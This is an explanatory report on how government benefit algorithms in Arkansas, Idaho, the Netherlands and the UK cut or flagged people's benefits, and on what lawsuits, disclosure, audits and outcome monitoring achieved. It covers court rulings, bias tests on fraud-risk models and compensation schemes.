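A defect in the notice is easy to fix. The department proposed an emergency rule reviving the formula, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The judge held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned the contempt order in 2019. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have gotten around the ban by "running to the legislature", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt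 of court order*.

The department could not go back to having nurses decide hours. The federal agency that supervises Medicaid had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to allocate them. It now told the state that it would not accept "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The legislature eventually told the department to get rid of the system, and a new one replaced it in January 2019.

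### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho set an annual budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, and the cost of their services had to stay within it. An assessor visited the person, filled in a six-page inventory of needs and typed the answers into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet began with a fixed sum, the "constant", and added or subtracted money for each relevant answer. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill set out part of the calculation for one woman, K.C., in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014). The first two adjustments were for her age and her living situation:

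$$24{,}476.75 - 3{,}190.68 + 8{,}881.87 = 30{,}167.94$$

Further additions and subtractions then produced her final budget in dollars. The spreadsheet did the arithmetic of a linear regression, but in hidden cells, as Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told a U.S. Senate committee (Eppink (2023), in *Testimony*).

In July 2011 the state changed the formula's weights, variables and constant. Many people's budgets fell, and the letters they received gave the new amount without explaining the decrease, according to a summary by Midpage (2015). One 26-year-old man, B.B., lost 27% of his budget. He needed a job coach to do his part-time job, which cost $13,650 a year to keep.

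The department later sent people spreadsheets with their answers from the current and previous years, and argued that they could work out what had changed. Winmill rejected this argument. The spreadsheets contained a good deal of information but did not explain the changes, because some answers had no effect on the budget and a person comparing the two years could not tell which differences mattered. He called it impermissible "burden shifting" to leave people to do the calculations and hope that their reasoning matched the department's.

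### The records behind the formula

The formula's weights came from data on earlier participants. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the department started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the department's systems, and others were incomplete or absurd, such as one giving a participant a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. The rest lacked essential assessment data, but nobody at the department realized this at the time.

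So the formula rested on about one in five of the original records. (Winmill puts the loss at 66% of the "original sample", which fits only if one starts counting after the first 1,300 had gone. From the full 3,512, the loss was 79%.)

The department replied that 733 cases were enough for a statistically significant sample. But the missing records had not disappeared at random. The department's own analyst found that one region, which includes the city of Caldwell, was substantially underrepresented because it had changed how it kept records. If the losses had been random, the department's answer would have been fair, since a regression does not need thousands of cases. Winmill also thought that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control.

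It is harder to say how well the formula predicted what people needed, because the ruling gives no overall measure of fit. Eppink testified that the employee who devised the formulas had used statistical software to predict people's spending, which is not the same as their needs. Someone who had gone without a service in earlier years would have had low spending but might still have needed the service.

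The court had some rough evidence of how often the formula was wrong. Department officials estimated that it gave an inadequate budget to between 10% and 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. When staff reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them. People with the worst budgets were presumably the most likely to seek reconsideration, so the formula's general error rate must have been lower than that. But the department had since abolished reconsideration by hand, which had caught these errors.

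Idaho responded that participants spent less, on average, than their budgets allowed. Judge Winmill pointed out that this could be true even if hundreds of people's budgets were too small.

The department knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so. It had never checked how many people received too little. A manager testified that the department had planned regular tests but stopped them during the litigation on legal advice, so the lawsuit may have delayed the repair of the faults it exposed.

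### Appeals that could not change a budget

Between 352 and 529 participants in Idaho appealed their budgets each year. Each appeal began with an informal review by one of two managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the statute nor any regulation defined that phrase, and people who were denied an increase did not learn why. They could then go to a hearing, but the hearing officer had no power to change a budget.

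The appellants were adults with severe disabilities, and 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. One service coordinator told the court that most of her clients could not read the notice. Coordinators received no pay specifically for time spent on appeals.

Model transparency could not have fixed all of this. A woman who had the full spreadsheet, its weights and a statistician to explain them would still have faced an official applying an undefined standard and then a hearing officer who could not give her more money. On 28 March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He ordered the department to plan improvements to the formula and regular tests of it, to define "health and safety", and to secure a competent representative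 for each person before it confirmed a cut.

### Trade secrets and copyright

The Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers have said that the department at first refused to release the formula because it was a trade secret. If so, the argument was weak. Eppink testified that the department had devised the formulas in-house, so it had no vendor's product to protect. Its staff had also brainstormed the questions for one of the two assessments and never validated them, so disclosure would have embarrassed the department but hardly helped a competitor.

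The department had already agreed to disclosure, first in the terms of an injunction and later in a partial settlement, so Winmill's 2014 and 2016 rulings did not have to settle that question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gives participants the right to inspect and copy the formulas, the software and the data that the department used to develop them. The settlement also gave the general public access to the methods and models.

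Copyright was a more serious obstacle. The budget also depended on a second assessment, a 20-page booklet called the Scales of Independent Behavior, owned by a commercial publisher. Assessors copied scores from 13 of its pages onto a worksheet by hand and added them up, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them, and hearing officers refused to let them use the booklet as evidence. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn how to answer.

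Winmill accepted that these concerns were genuine but still found a violation of due process, because nobody can prove a scoring error without seeing the scores. He suggested giving participants only the pages they needed, under an order restricting their use. Courts often handle confidential material this way, and the Arkansas lawyers had agreed to a similar arrangement.

The dispute resumed when Idaho considered replacing the booklet with another commercial assessment, whose publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to see the manual. In 2023, 11 years into the case, a magistrate judge ruled that an unconditional ban on showing them the manual "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho's *Judge Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023).

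Secrecy has also hindered people who tried to obtain an algorithm without first challenging a benefit decision. Legal Aid of Arkansas filed a freedom-of-information request about software that had wrongly flagged thousands of pandemic unemployment claims and delayed some payments for more than a year. The state claimed an exemption and released the information only after a ruling by the Arkansas Supreme Court (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2022). In Nebraska, a disabled resident backed by four nonprofits sued the state in 2026 over a new assessment system. One of their lawyers argued that people "should not have to guess" how the state makes such decisions (Legal Aid of Nebraska, *Nebraskan with disabilities backed by four nonprofits sues state*, 2026).

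### What opening the formulas achieved

In both Arkansas and Idaho, events were less orderly than a court forcing the state to disclose its formula, experts finding the fault, and a judge then stopping the cuts.

| | Arkansas | Idaho |
|---|---|---|
| New or revised formula | January 2016 | July 2011 |
| First lawsuit | 2016 | 2012 |
| Order protecting everyone in the programme | May 2018 | March 2014 |
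| Ground for that order | The state did not announce the formula before adopting it | The state's letters did not explain the cuts |
| Main fault found inside the model | Software mishandled two diagnoses | Developers could use only a fifth of the records |
| Ruling that the formula was unreliable | None in the 2016–2018 cases | March 2016 |
| Replacement | January 2019 | Still under consideration in 2023 |

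In both states, the court order that covered everyone was based on procedural grounds. Idaho's participants regained their earlier level of services two years before the court ruled on the quality of the data. A sceptic could conclude that lawyers never needed to know how the models worked.

That goes too far, at least for Idaho. The 2014 order only barred cuts until the department wrote a better letter, and a clear letter could still have explained a bad formula. To win a ruling against the formula itself, the plaintiffs had to know about the discarded records. When the department objected to paying for the hours their lawyers had spent investigating the budget tool, Winmill replied that understanding it had been "crucial" to the arguments that won. He awarded them $400,234 in fees, a fair indication of what it cost to get that far. In Arkansas, evidence about how the model worked probably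 mattered more to journalists and legislators than to judges.

These results fit a wider pattern in Stewart's 168 cases. People without access to evidence won one of the 11 cases that had ended, while those with access won 93%. But Stewart thinks the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court.

If Arkansas had published its software before the launch, someone could have entered two imaginary patients, identical except that one had diabetes, and checked whether the software assigned each the right hours of care. Legal Aid had good reason to run such a test and was able to sue, and a correction would have applied to everyone with diabetes. The coding errors therefore meet all four parts of the prevention test, and publication would probably have prevented wrongful cuts for hundreds of people.

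Idaho also passes the test, but only if disclosure includes the data. An outsider would have learned very little from the formula alone, since subtracting $3,190.68 for a person's age doesn't look wrong. A one-page account of how 3,512 records became 733 would have alarmed any statistician, and the department could have written it in 2011.

### Care after the formulas

Publishing the formulas would have done less to change the states' desire to cut spending or their freedom to do it. States have turned to such tools partly to contain costs as demand for home care grows, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. An accurate, fully public formula can still provide meager benefits. The Idaho plaintiffs asked Winmill to rule that any cut made for budgetary reasons unlawfully put them at risk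 of being institutionalized. He refused, because the law does not require a state to ignore its budget.

Idaho's participants nevertheless did fairly well. The injunction barred the department from cutting their services below pre-July 2011 levels until it had given them proper notice and a chance at a fair hearing. The department estimated that restoring the budgets would cost $16.4 million, or about $4,500 per participant. The protection lasted for years, largely because the court kept finding the department's proposed notices inadequate.

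Recipients in Arkansas fared worse. Under the system that replaced the groups in 2019, a nurse employed by Optum asks the questions, an algorithm places people in tiers, and the department draws up a care plan. That year the department ended Ginger Elder's care and cut Jacquelyn Dearmore's from 143 hours a month to 103 (28%). Early in 2020 it cut Benjamin Taylor's from 137 hours a month to 86.75 (37%). These figures come from the plaintiffs' complaint, as summarised in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Elder v. Putnam* (2021). The complaint also says that the department received 497 appeals about the programme in 2019 and had expected the new system to cause many.

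The cases of three people who sued show that removing a bad formula did not guarantee anyone their old hours. Three cases are too few to establish whether recipients as a group recovered the hours they had lost in 2016. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *AR Choices Program Case* describes the replacement as having problems of its own.

All three had appealed in time and asked to keep their care until a hearing, as was their right, but they lost it anyway. According to the complaint, the department's computers automatically cut benefits within ten days of sending a notice, and people had the same ten days to appeal if they wanted to keep their care. To prevent the cut, several offices had to enter information by hand, which took at least three working days. About 30 people lost services this way. Legal Aid of Arkansas had warned the department of the problem at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019, according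 to its *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023).

Dearmore's notice did not mention that her hours had gone down. In December 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the three to seek damages from the officials personally, holding that recipients had a clearly established right to specific notice of a reduction (Midpage's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022)).

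To keep his carer while he waited for a hearing, Taylor needed the department to change what its computers did when it received an appeal. Publishing the new algorithm would not have done that. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, including legal costs, and agreed to rewrite its notices and appeal procedures for everyone in the programme, then roughly 11,000 people. It also agreed to report regularly to Legal Aid, whose earlier warnings it had not been obliged to act on.

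## Fraud-risk models in the Netherlands that outsiders examined

The tax administration's childcare model was one of several that Dutch authorities have used to choose which benefit recipients to investigate for fraud. An investigation can burden even people who did nothing wrong and lose no money, because officials may read their bank statements or visit their homes.

Outsiders have examined four other models, with very different degrees of access. The government kept its SyRI model secret even from the judges who ruled on it, while Rotterdam gave its model to journalists after long negotiations. The student-grant agency used a table of points simple enough to apply by hand, and Amsterdam designed its model to be easy to interpret and released the code on request. Access made discrimination easier to find, but investigators could rarely tell how unequal a model's effects were just by reading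 it. They also needed figures on whom it had selected, broken down by group.

### SyRI and the 2020 judgment

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), combined data held by the tax authority, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. Parliament passed the SyRI legislation without debate, although the data protection authority and the Council of State had both criticised how few limits it placed on the personal data officials could collect.

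In each project, the participating bodies chose a risk model and sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, merged the files and compared the records with the model's indicators. It then restored the names in the suspicious cases and passed them to the social affairs ministry for a second analysis. The government gave a few examples of possible indicators, such as a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year, which might mean that someone has hidden assets. It kept the real indicators, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret, even from parliament, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection.

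Six organisations, including a trade union and several privacy groups, challenged the legislation. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right for a legitimate purpose, but it must strike a fair balance between the two. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate purpose and that using new technology for it made sense. But the law let officials combine 17 broad categories of data without having to tell people that they had done so or had filed a risk report. Because the model was secret, the court found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to show that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate.

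The court made much narrower findings about harm to individuals. It was reviewing legislation, so it did not decide whether SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, and it could not test the system's accuracy because it did not have the model. It held that a risk report significantly affects the person it concerns, although the report has no legal effect of its own. It also warned that SyRI might link people to fraud because of their low income or immigrant background, and noted that the authorities had used it only in poor neighbourhoods, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

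The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. This probably had little effect on fraud detection, since the system seems never to have found much fraud.

Nobody outside the government knows whether the model had a fault to disclose, so outsiders cannot answer the first question of the prevention test. Secrecy was part of the legal defect, and the ruling ended the system for everyone. But *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* points out that a court might approve a similar system if the state were more open about it. Such a system could still select people unfairly, even if the government had published its model.

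### Rotterdam's 500 decision trees

In 2017 Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some had to hand over documents, and investigators visited the homes of others, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit.

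*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the system. The city first released the source code and a list of variables, and in autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the city had mistakenly included the individual records, without names, in the file with the charts. The most thorough outside examination of a Dutch welfare model relied partly on these records.

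The model was a gradient boosting machine with 500 decision trees. Each tree used the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, to give that person a value. Each new tree corrected for the mistakes of the previous ones, and the program combined all the values into a score between 0 and 1. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Someone with enough patience could follow one recipient through all 500 trees, but would learn little about anyone else because the effect of each answer depended on many others.

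The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023). Officials had recorded an irregularity in about half of these cases, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. They had chosen some of the training cases because of anonymous tips, or while investigating a particular group, so the model could learn where officials had looked instead of where the fraud was. The data included 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher.

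Braun and colleagues ran two tests on the variables. In the first, they compared people as they appeared in the data, to see whether women, for example, were as likely as men to be in the riskiest tenth:

$$P(\text{high risk} \mid \text{woman}) = P(\text{high risk} \mid \text{man})$$

In the second, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to female in one and male in the other, and scored both. Because nothing else differed, any gap in scores came from the gender variable itself.

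The results for parents show why both tests were necessary. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only parenthood, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of 1.09. Most of the disparity therefore came from other variables associated with having children, such as the length of a past relationship. An auditor who tested only the parenthood variable would have missed most of this disparity.

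The model flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as otherwise identical people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as often as men. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model flagged them more than five times as often as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

The model that produced these disparities was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud, according to the city's own evaluation. If random checks found irregularities in 21% of cases, checks guided by the model would have found them in about 32%, so roughly two-thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.

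The journalists never received the outcomes of the investigations used to train the model, so they could show that it selected groups unequally, but not that it was wrong about some groups more often than others. If young people broke the rules more often, even an accurate model would flag more of them. Even with the outcomes, the journalists could not have settled this question, because officials find more fraud in groups they investigate more.

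### Whether earlier disclosure would have helped in Rotterdam

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists obtained it. PS News reports that government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city says its own assessments also found bias that it could not remove after changing the variables four times. The model's code included a script to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

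van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases before it introduced the model, by scrutinising its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. (They date the end of the system to 2023, two years after the city had suspended it.) For language, this is convincing. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination on grounds of origin, so a lawyer could have objected to the list of variables without running the model. For parenthood, a reader of the list could have guessed that there was a problem, but not that the disparity was 1.7 rather than 1.09.

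If the city had published the list in 2017, model transparency would probably have prevented harm, at least from the language variables. Ending the model earlier could have changed who was investigated in several thousand cases. The disclosure to journalists in 2022 came too late for that, and its main effect was to show other cities what to avoid.

### The student-grant agency's table of points

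Dutch students can claim a grant for living away from their parents, and some have claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency, known by its Dutch initials DUO, used a risk score to help decide whom to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce the whole formula:

$$\text{risk score} = R_1 \times (R_2 + R_3)$$

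$R_1$ depends on the type of education and ranges from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training. $R_2$ comes from a table of students' ages and distances from their parents' homes. $R_3$ is an adjustment, often zero, that depends partly on the student's age when she registered at the new address.

Two 21-year-old students who live 3 kilometres from their parents each get 65 points from the table for age and distance. If neither needs an adjustment, a student in the lowest levels of vocational training scores 1.2 × 65 = 78, and a university student scores 0.8 × 65 = 52. DUO's threshold for high risk was 60 points, so only the vocational student counted as high risk.

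DUO staff then reviewed the list by hand and chose students for home visits. A contractor carried out the visits, and DUO decided whether to reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

Nothing in the table refers to a student's origin. Suspicion of discrimination arose in 2023, when journalists asked lawyers about the students they represented in these disputes. Of 376 students, 367 had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, which DUO later hired to investigate. The figure could not prove discrimination, because the lawyers' clients were not a random sample of the students DUO had checked, but it was high enough to warrant investigation. The education minister immediately stopped the risk-based selection and replaced it with random checks. Students had won one in four of their court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

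### How auditors found what the table did not show

A reader would have needed to know how many students with a migration background were in each type of education, in each age group and at each distance from their parents to see from the formula that it disadvantaged them. DUO did not have this information. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) explains that European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, and that the first investigators had to rely on surnames and estimates. On 6 May 2024 the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, gave Algorithm Audit group-level figures on students' origins at each stage of the process.

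Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament from the education minister, summarises the results. The formula rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then picked them for home visits six times as often. The risk ratings probably contributed to the gap in home visits, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

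The auditors found no sign that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. Some of the disparity may have come from the instructions, which excluded student houses and care institutions from visits. Anyone who audited only the formula would have missed this. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, similarly concluded that inequalities in a public hiring service in Barcelona could arise from the software, the staff and the data together.

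Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could find such a problem without any data on origin. Their program starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the risk ratings vary most. For 2014 it produced three clusters, which they compared with the figures from Statistics Netherlands.

| Typical members of the cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
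|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The program formed its clusters from the same three facts that determined the score, so one cluster could be expected to score much higher than the others. Only the table's last column shows that this cluster is related to origin. The clusters also give just a rough idea of the disparity. If students of all origins within a cluster had the same chance of a high rating, the table would imply that the formula rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, and 18% of the others. That ratio of about 1.5 is lower than the twofold difference in the direct figures, which compare students with a non-European background only with students of Dutch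 origin. A tool like this can help show where to look, but it cannot replace data on the groups themselves.

An unequal effect can be lawful. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) that indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Once there is enough evidence to presume discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it.

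DUO's criteria could not meet that standard. In 2014 and 2017 the agency had also checked random samples of students, and a later analysis of those samples showed that age and type of education did not adequately predict misuse of the grant. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. DUO could have discovered these weaknesses years earlier, but nobody had properly evaluated the formula.

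Publishing the table in 2012 would therefore probably have failed the first question of the prevention test. Some readers might have wondered about the penalty for vocational students, but they would have had no proof. Annual figures on the origins of the students DUO selected would have passed that question. The government's response in 2023 suggests that such figures would have ended the system for everyone. They would have needed to be public, because DUO and the ministry had not done enough about earlier private warnings about the checks.

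### Refunds and compensation for students

On 29 October 2024 a court in Overijssel annulled one student's penalty because DUO had obtained its evidence through discriminatory selection. Two weeks later the minister announced a decision to reverse every fine and repayment resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012. The reversal affected about 10,000 students and would cost €61 million, including €14 million for administration. The same day, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, the data protection authority published its finding that DUO had broken European data protection law.

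Students get the refund without applying, even if they never appealed. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, long let its fraud findings stand on the grounds that people had missed deadlines. The minister acknowledged that some students who had deliberately cheated would also get their money back. DUO could not tell them apart from the others because the evidence was inadmissible and there was no way to establish afterwards where a student had lived.

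The refunds did not cover other damage, such as the mental health problems that many former students reported. In April 2026 the government accepted liability for this as well. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out what it will offer:

| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit but no penalty, 2012–2023 | 12,000 | €500 |
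| Home visit and a fine or repayment, 2012–2023 | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Home visit during trials of the method, 2009–2012 | up to 4,000 | One of the above, if they come forward |

A student who chooses the individual assessment gives up the fixed offer, has to prove the damage and may end up with less. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some students doubted it could be objective. The government will pay for independent legal help. It expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030. A student whom DUO fined in 2012 could wait up to 18 years for a final settlement.

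### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam designed its Smart Check model to screen new welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city released its code and documents as soon as journalists requested them in January 2023. It also described the model in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, where it said it had analysed the model for bias.

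Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up contributions from individual variables so that a person can see how much each one raised or lowered a score. It had only 15 variables, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. Its designers knew that some of the variables might still be closely related to those characteristics, so they tested its results by group. Lighthouse Reports obtained the figures for the original version:

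| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of all applicants did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

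No adjustment could have equalised everything. For any group,

$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = (1 - p) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

where $p$ is the share of the group whose applications do merit investigation, and the false positive rate is the answer to the third question in the table. The figures imply that $p$ was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. Suppose the city had brought the share wrongly flagged to exactly 15% in both groups. The model would still have flagged about 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, and only 28% of such Dutch applicants. The values of $p$ also depend on caseworkers' past judgements, which the city admitted were subjective.

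### The pilot and the reversed bias

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

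To correct this, the city retrained the model after reweighting the past applications it learned from. Among applications that had merited investigation, the city gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. Among applications that had not merited investigation, it did the opposite. The difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew.

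From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also failed at its main task, because the city investigated more people but was barely more likely to find a problem in each case. Amsterdam shelved the project in late November 2023.

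Part of the failure probably came from using a threshold that suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The new weights may have overcorrected, and chance may also have played a part over only three months.

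Smart Check had few variables, a readable design, open code and a successful bias test, but none of this showed how it would treat the people who applied that summer. The city found out because it kept measuring wrongful flags by group after the launch, and it was willing to stop. Under the prevention test, monitoring the outcomes achieved what disclosing the model could not. Some applicants still went through needless investigations during the pilot, which the city could probably have avoided. If it had run the corrected model alongside its caseworkers without acting on the scores, as it had with the original version, it might have seen the reversal before it affected anyone. It could also have compared the model with the caseworkers, which was impossible once the model had replaced them.

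### Outcome data and the future of profiling

Authorities can produce figures by group without exposing individuals. Statistics Netherlands rounded its student numbers to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them only the totals. The journalists had to place some trust in the city because they could not see the records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The external investigation of DUO's checks took about half a year, and the minister told parliament that examining every process this way would take several years.

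Random checks make such tests more informative because they show how common errors are among people no model has selected. Rotterdam got its 21% this way, and analysts used random checks to find that two of DUO's criteria did not work. Random checks also give everyone roughly the same chance of being investigated, though a home visit is just as intrusive.

Dutch policymakers disagree about whether to go back to risk models. In 2024 the education minister said that risk-based checks still seemed necessary for effective enforcement, and promised that independent experts would help test any new algorithm for student grants. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). The commission warned that filtering people by postcode,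 education or income can easily introduce unlawful distinctions.

The results of these systems support the commission. SyRI apparently found little fraud, Rotterdam's model was only modestly better than chance, most of DUO's criteria had no proven value, and Amsterdam's model did not noticeably improve on its caseworkers. These cases do not prove that every risk model is useless, because a model that worked well might never have attracted this much scrutiny. But before using one, an authority should have to show, with random checks and results by group, that the model finds enough additional fraud to justify wrongly singling people out.

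## Universal Credit in the United Kingdom: a published rule that still caused hardship

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. It combines six older benefits, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recalculates most awards automatically every month. Anyone can read the rules for that calculation in the regulations. The department has published far less about the machine-learning models it uses or tests to pick out suspicious claims. The hardship that this section describes first came from the public rules.

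Automation has also helped claimants. Between mid-March and late June 2020, at the start of the pandemic, about 3.4 million people applied, roughly six times as many as in the same period of 2019. Human Rights Watch reports that the department credited the automated design with helping it cope with the demand.

### How two wages end up in one month

Each award covers a one-month "assessment period", which starts on the day of the month when the claimant first became entitled, normally the day she claimed. Employers report wages to the tax authority as they pay them, and the tax authority passes the figures to the department. The program counts all pay the claimant received in the period, and the department pays the award within seven days of the period's end.

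Parents and people whose health limits their work can earn a fixed sum, the work allowance, before their award falls. The department then applies the taper, which reduces the award by a percentage of any earnings above the allowance.

Suppose a mother earns £1,600 a month, with a work allowance of £400 and a taper of 55%. In an ordinary month the department deducts:

$$0.55 \times (1{,}600 - 400) = 660$$

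Over two months that comes to £1,320. Her payday is the 28th, and because she claimed on the 28th, her assessment periods run from the 28th to the 27th. One month the 28th is a Saturday, so her employer pays her on Friday the 27th. That period already contains the previous month's wage, and the next period will contain none. The deduction for the first period is:

$$0.55 \times (3{,}200 - 400) = 1{,}540$$

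Nothing comes off in the second period, but she has still lost £220 overall, because she could not use her second £400 allowance. If her maximum award is £1,600, the two months compare as follows:

| | Wages counted | Deductions | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paydays | £1,600, then £1,600 | £660, then £660 | £940, then £940 |
| One payday moves | £3,200, then £0 | £1,540, then £0 | £60, then £1,600 |

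In 2018, a claimant whose payday and assessment period both fell at the end of the month had four assessment periods with no wage, so she couldn't use her work allowance in those periods. For a single parent who received help with housing costs, the allowance was £192 and the taper was 63%, so she lost about £484 over the year.

### The Johnson judgment

Danielle Johnson, who earned £472 a month serving school dinners, put her loss at £500 a year. She and three other single mothers took the Department for Work and Pensions to court in 2018. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes how swings in their payments affected them. Claire Woods received well over £1,000 in some months and £64 in another. She turned down a promotion and put off a career in the National Health Service, which pays staff at the end of the month. Instead, she worked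 for a livestock auction that agreed to pay her in the first week. Erin Barrett fell about £1,800 behind with her rent, relied on food banks and twice attempted suicide.

The regulations required the department to base earnings on "the actual amounts received" in a period. In January 2019 the High Court held that this wording allowed the department to count a wage in the month it was for. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lady Justice Rose reasoned that this reading would also cover commissions, bonuses and tradesmen's advance payments, and that officials would have to examine each one, although the regulations were designed for automated processing.

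The women won on a different ground. On 22 June 2020 the judges held that the department's refusal to write an exception for this problem was irrational, because no reasonable minister would have struck the balance that way. The threshold for such a finding is very high, but the problem was predictable, affected many thousands of people who could not avoid it, and discouraged work, which Universal Credit was supposed to encourage.

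The department had argued that a complex system needs clear rules and that hard cases are inevitable. It also cited the cost of changing the system. One official estimated that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, while another spoke of hundreds of millions. Correcting an award by hand would take about an hour and a half. Rose doubted the claim that the program could not be changed to recognise two similar wages around a weekend or bank holiday. In 2012, when a minister worried that claimants might manipulate their pay, officials told him the program might be able to flag large changes in earnings.

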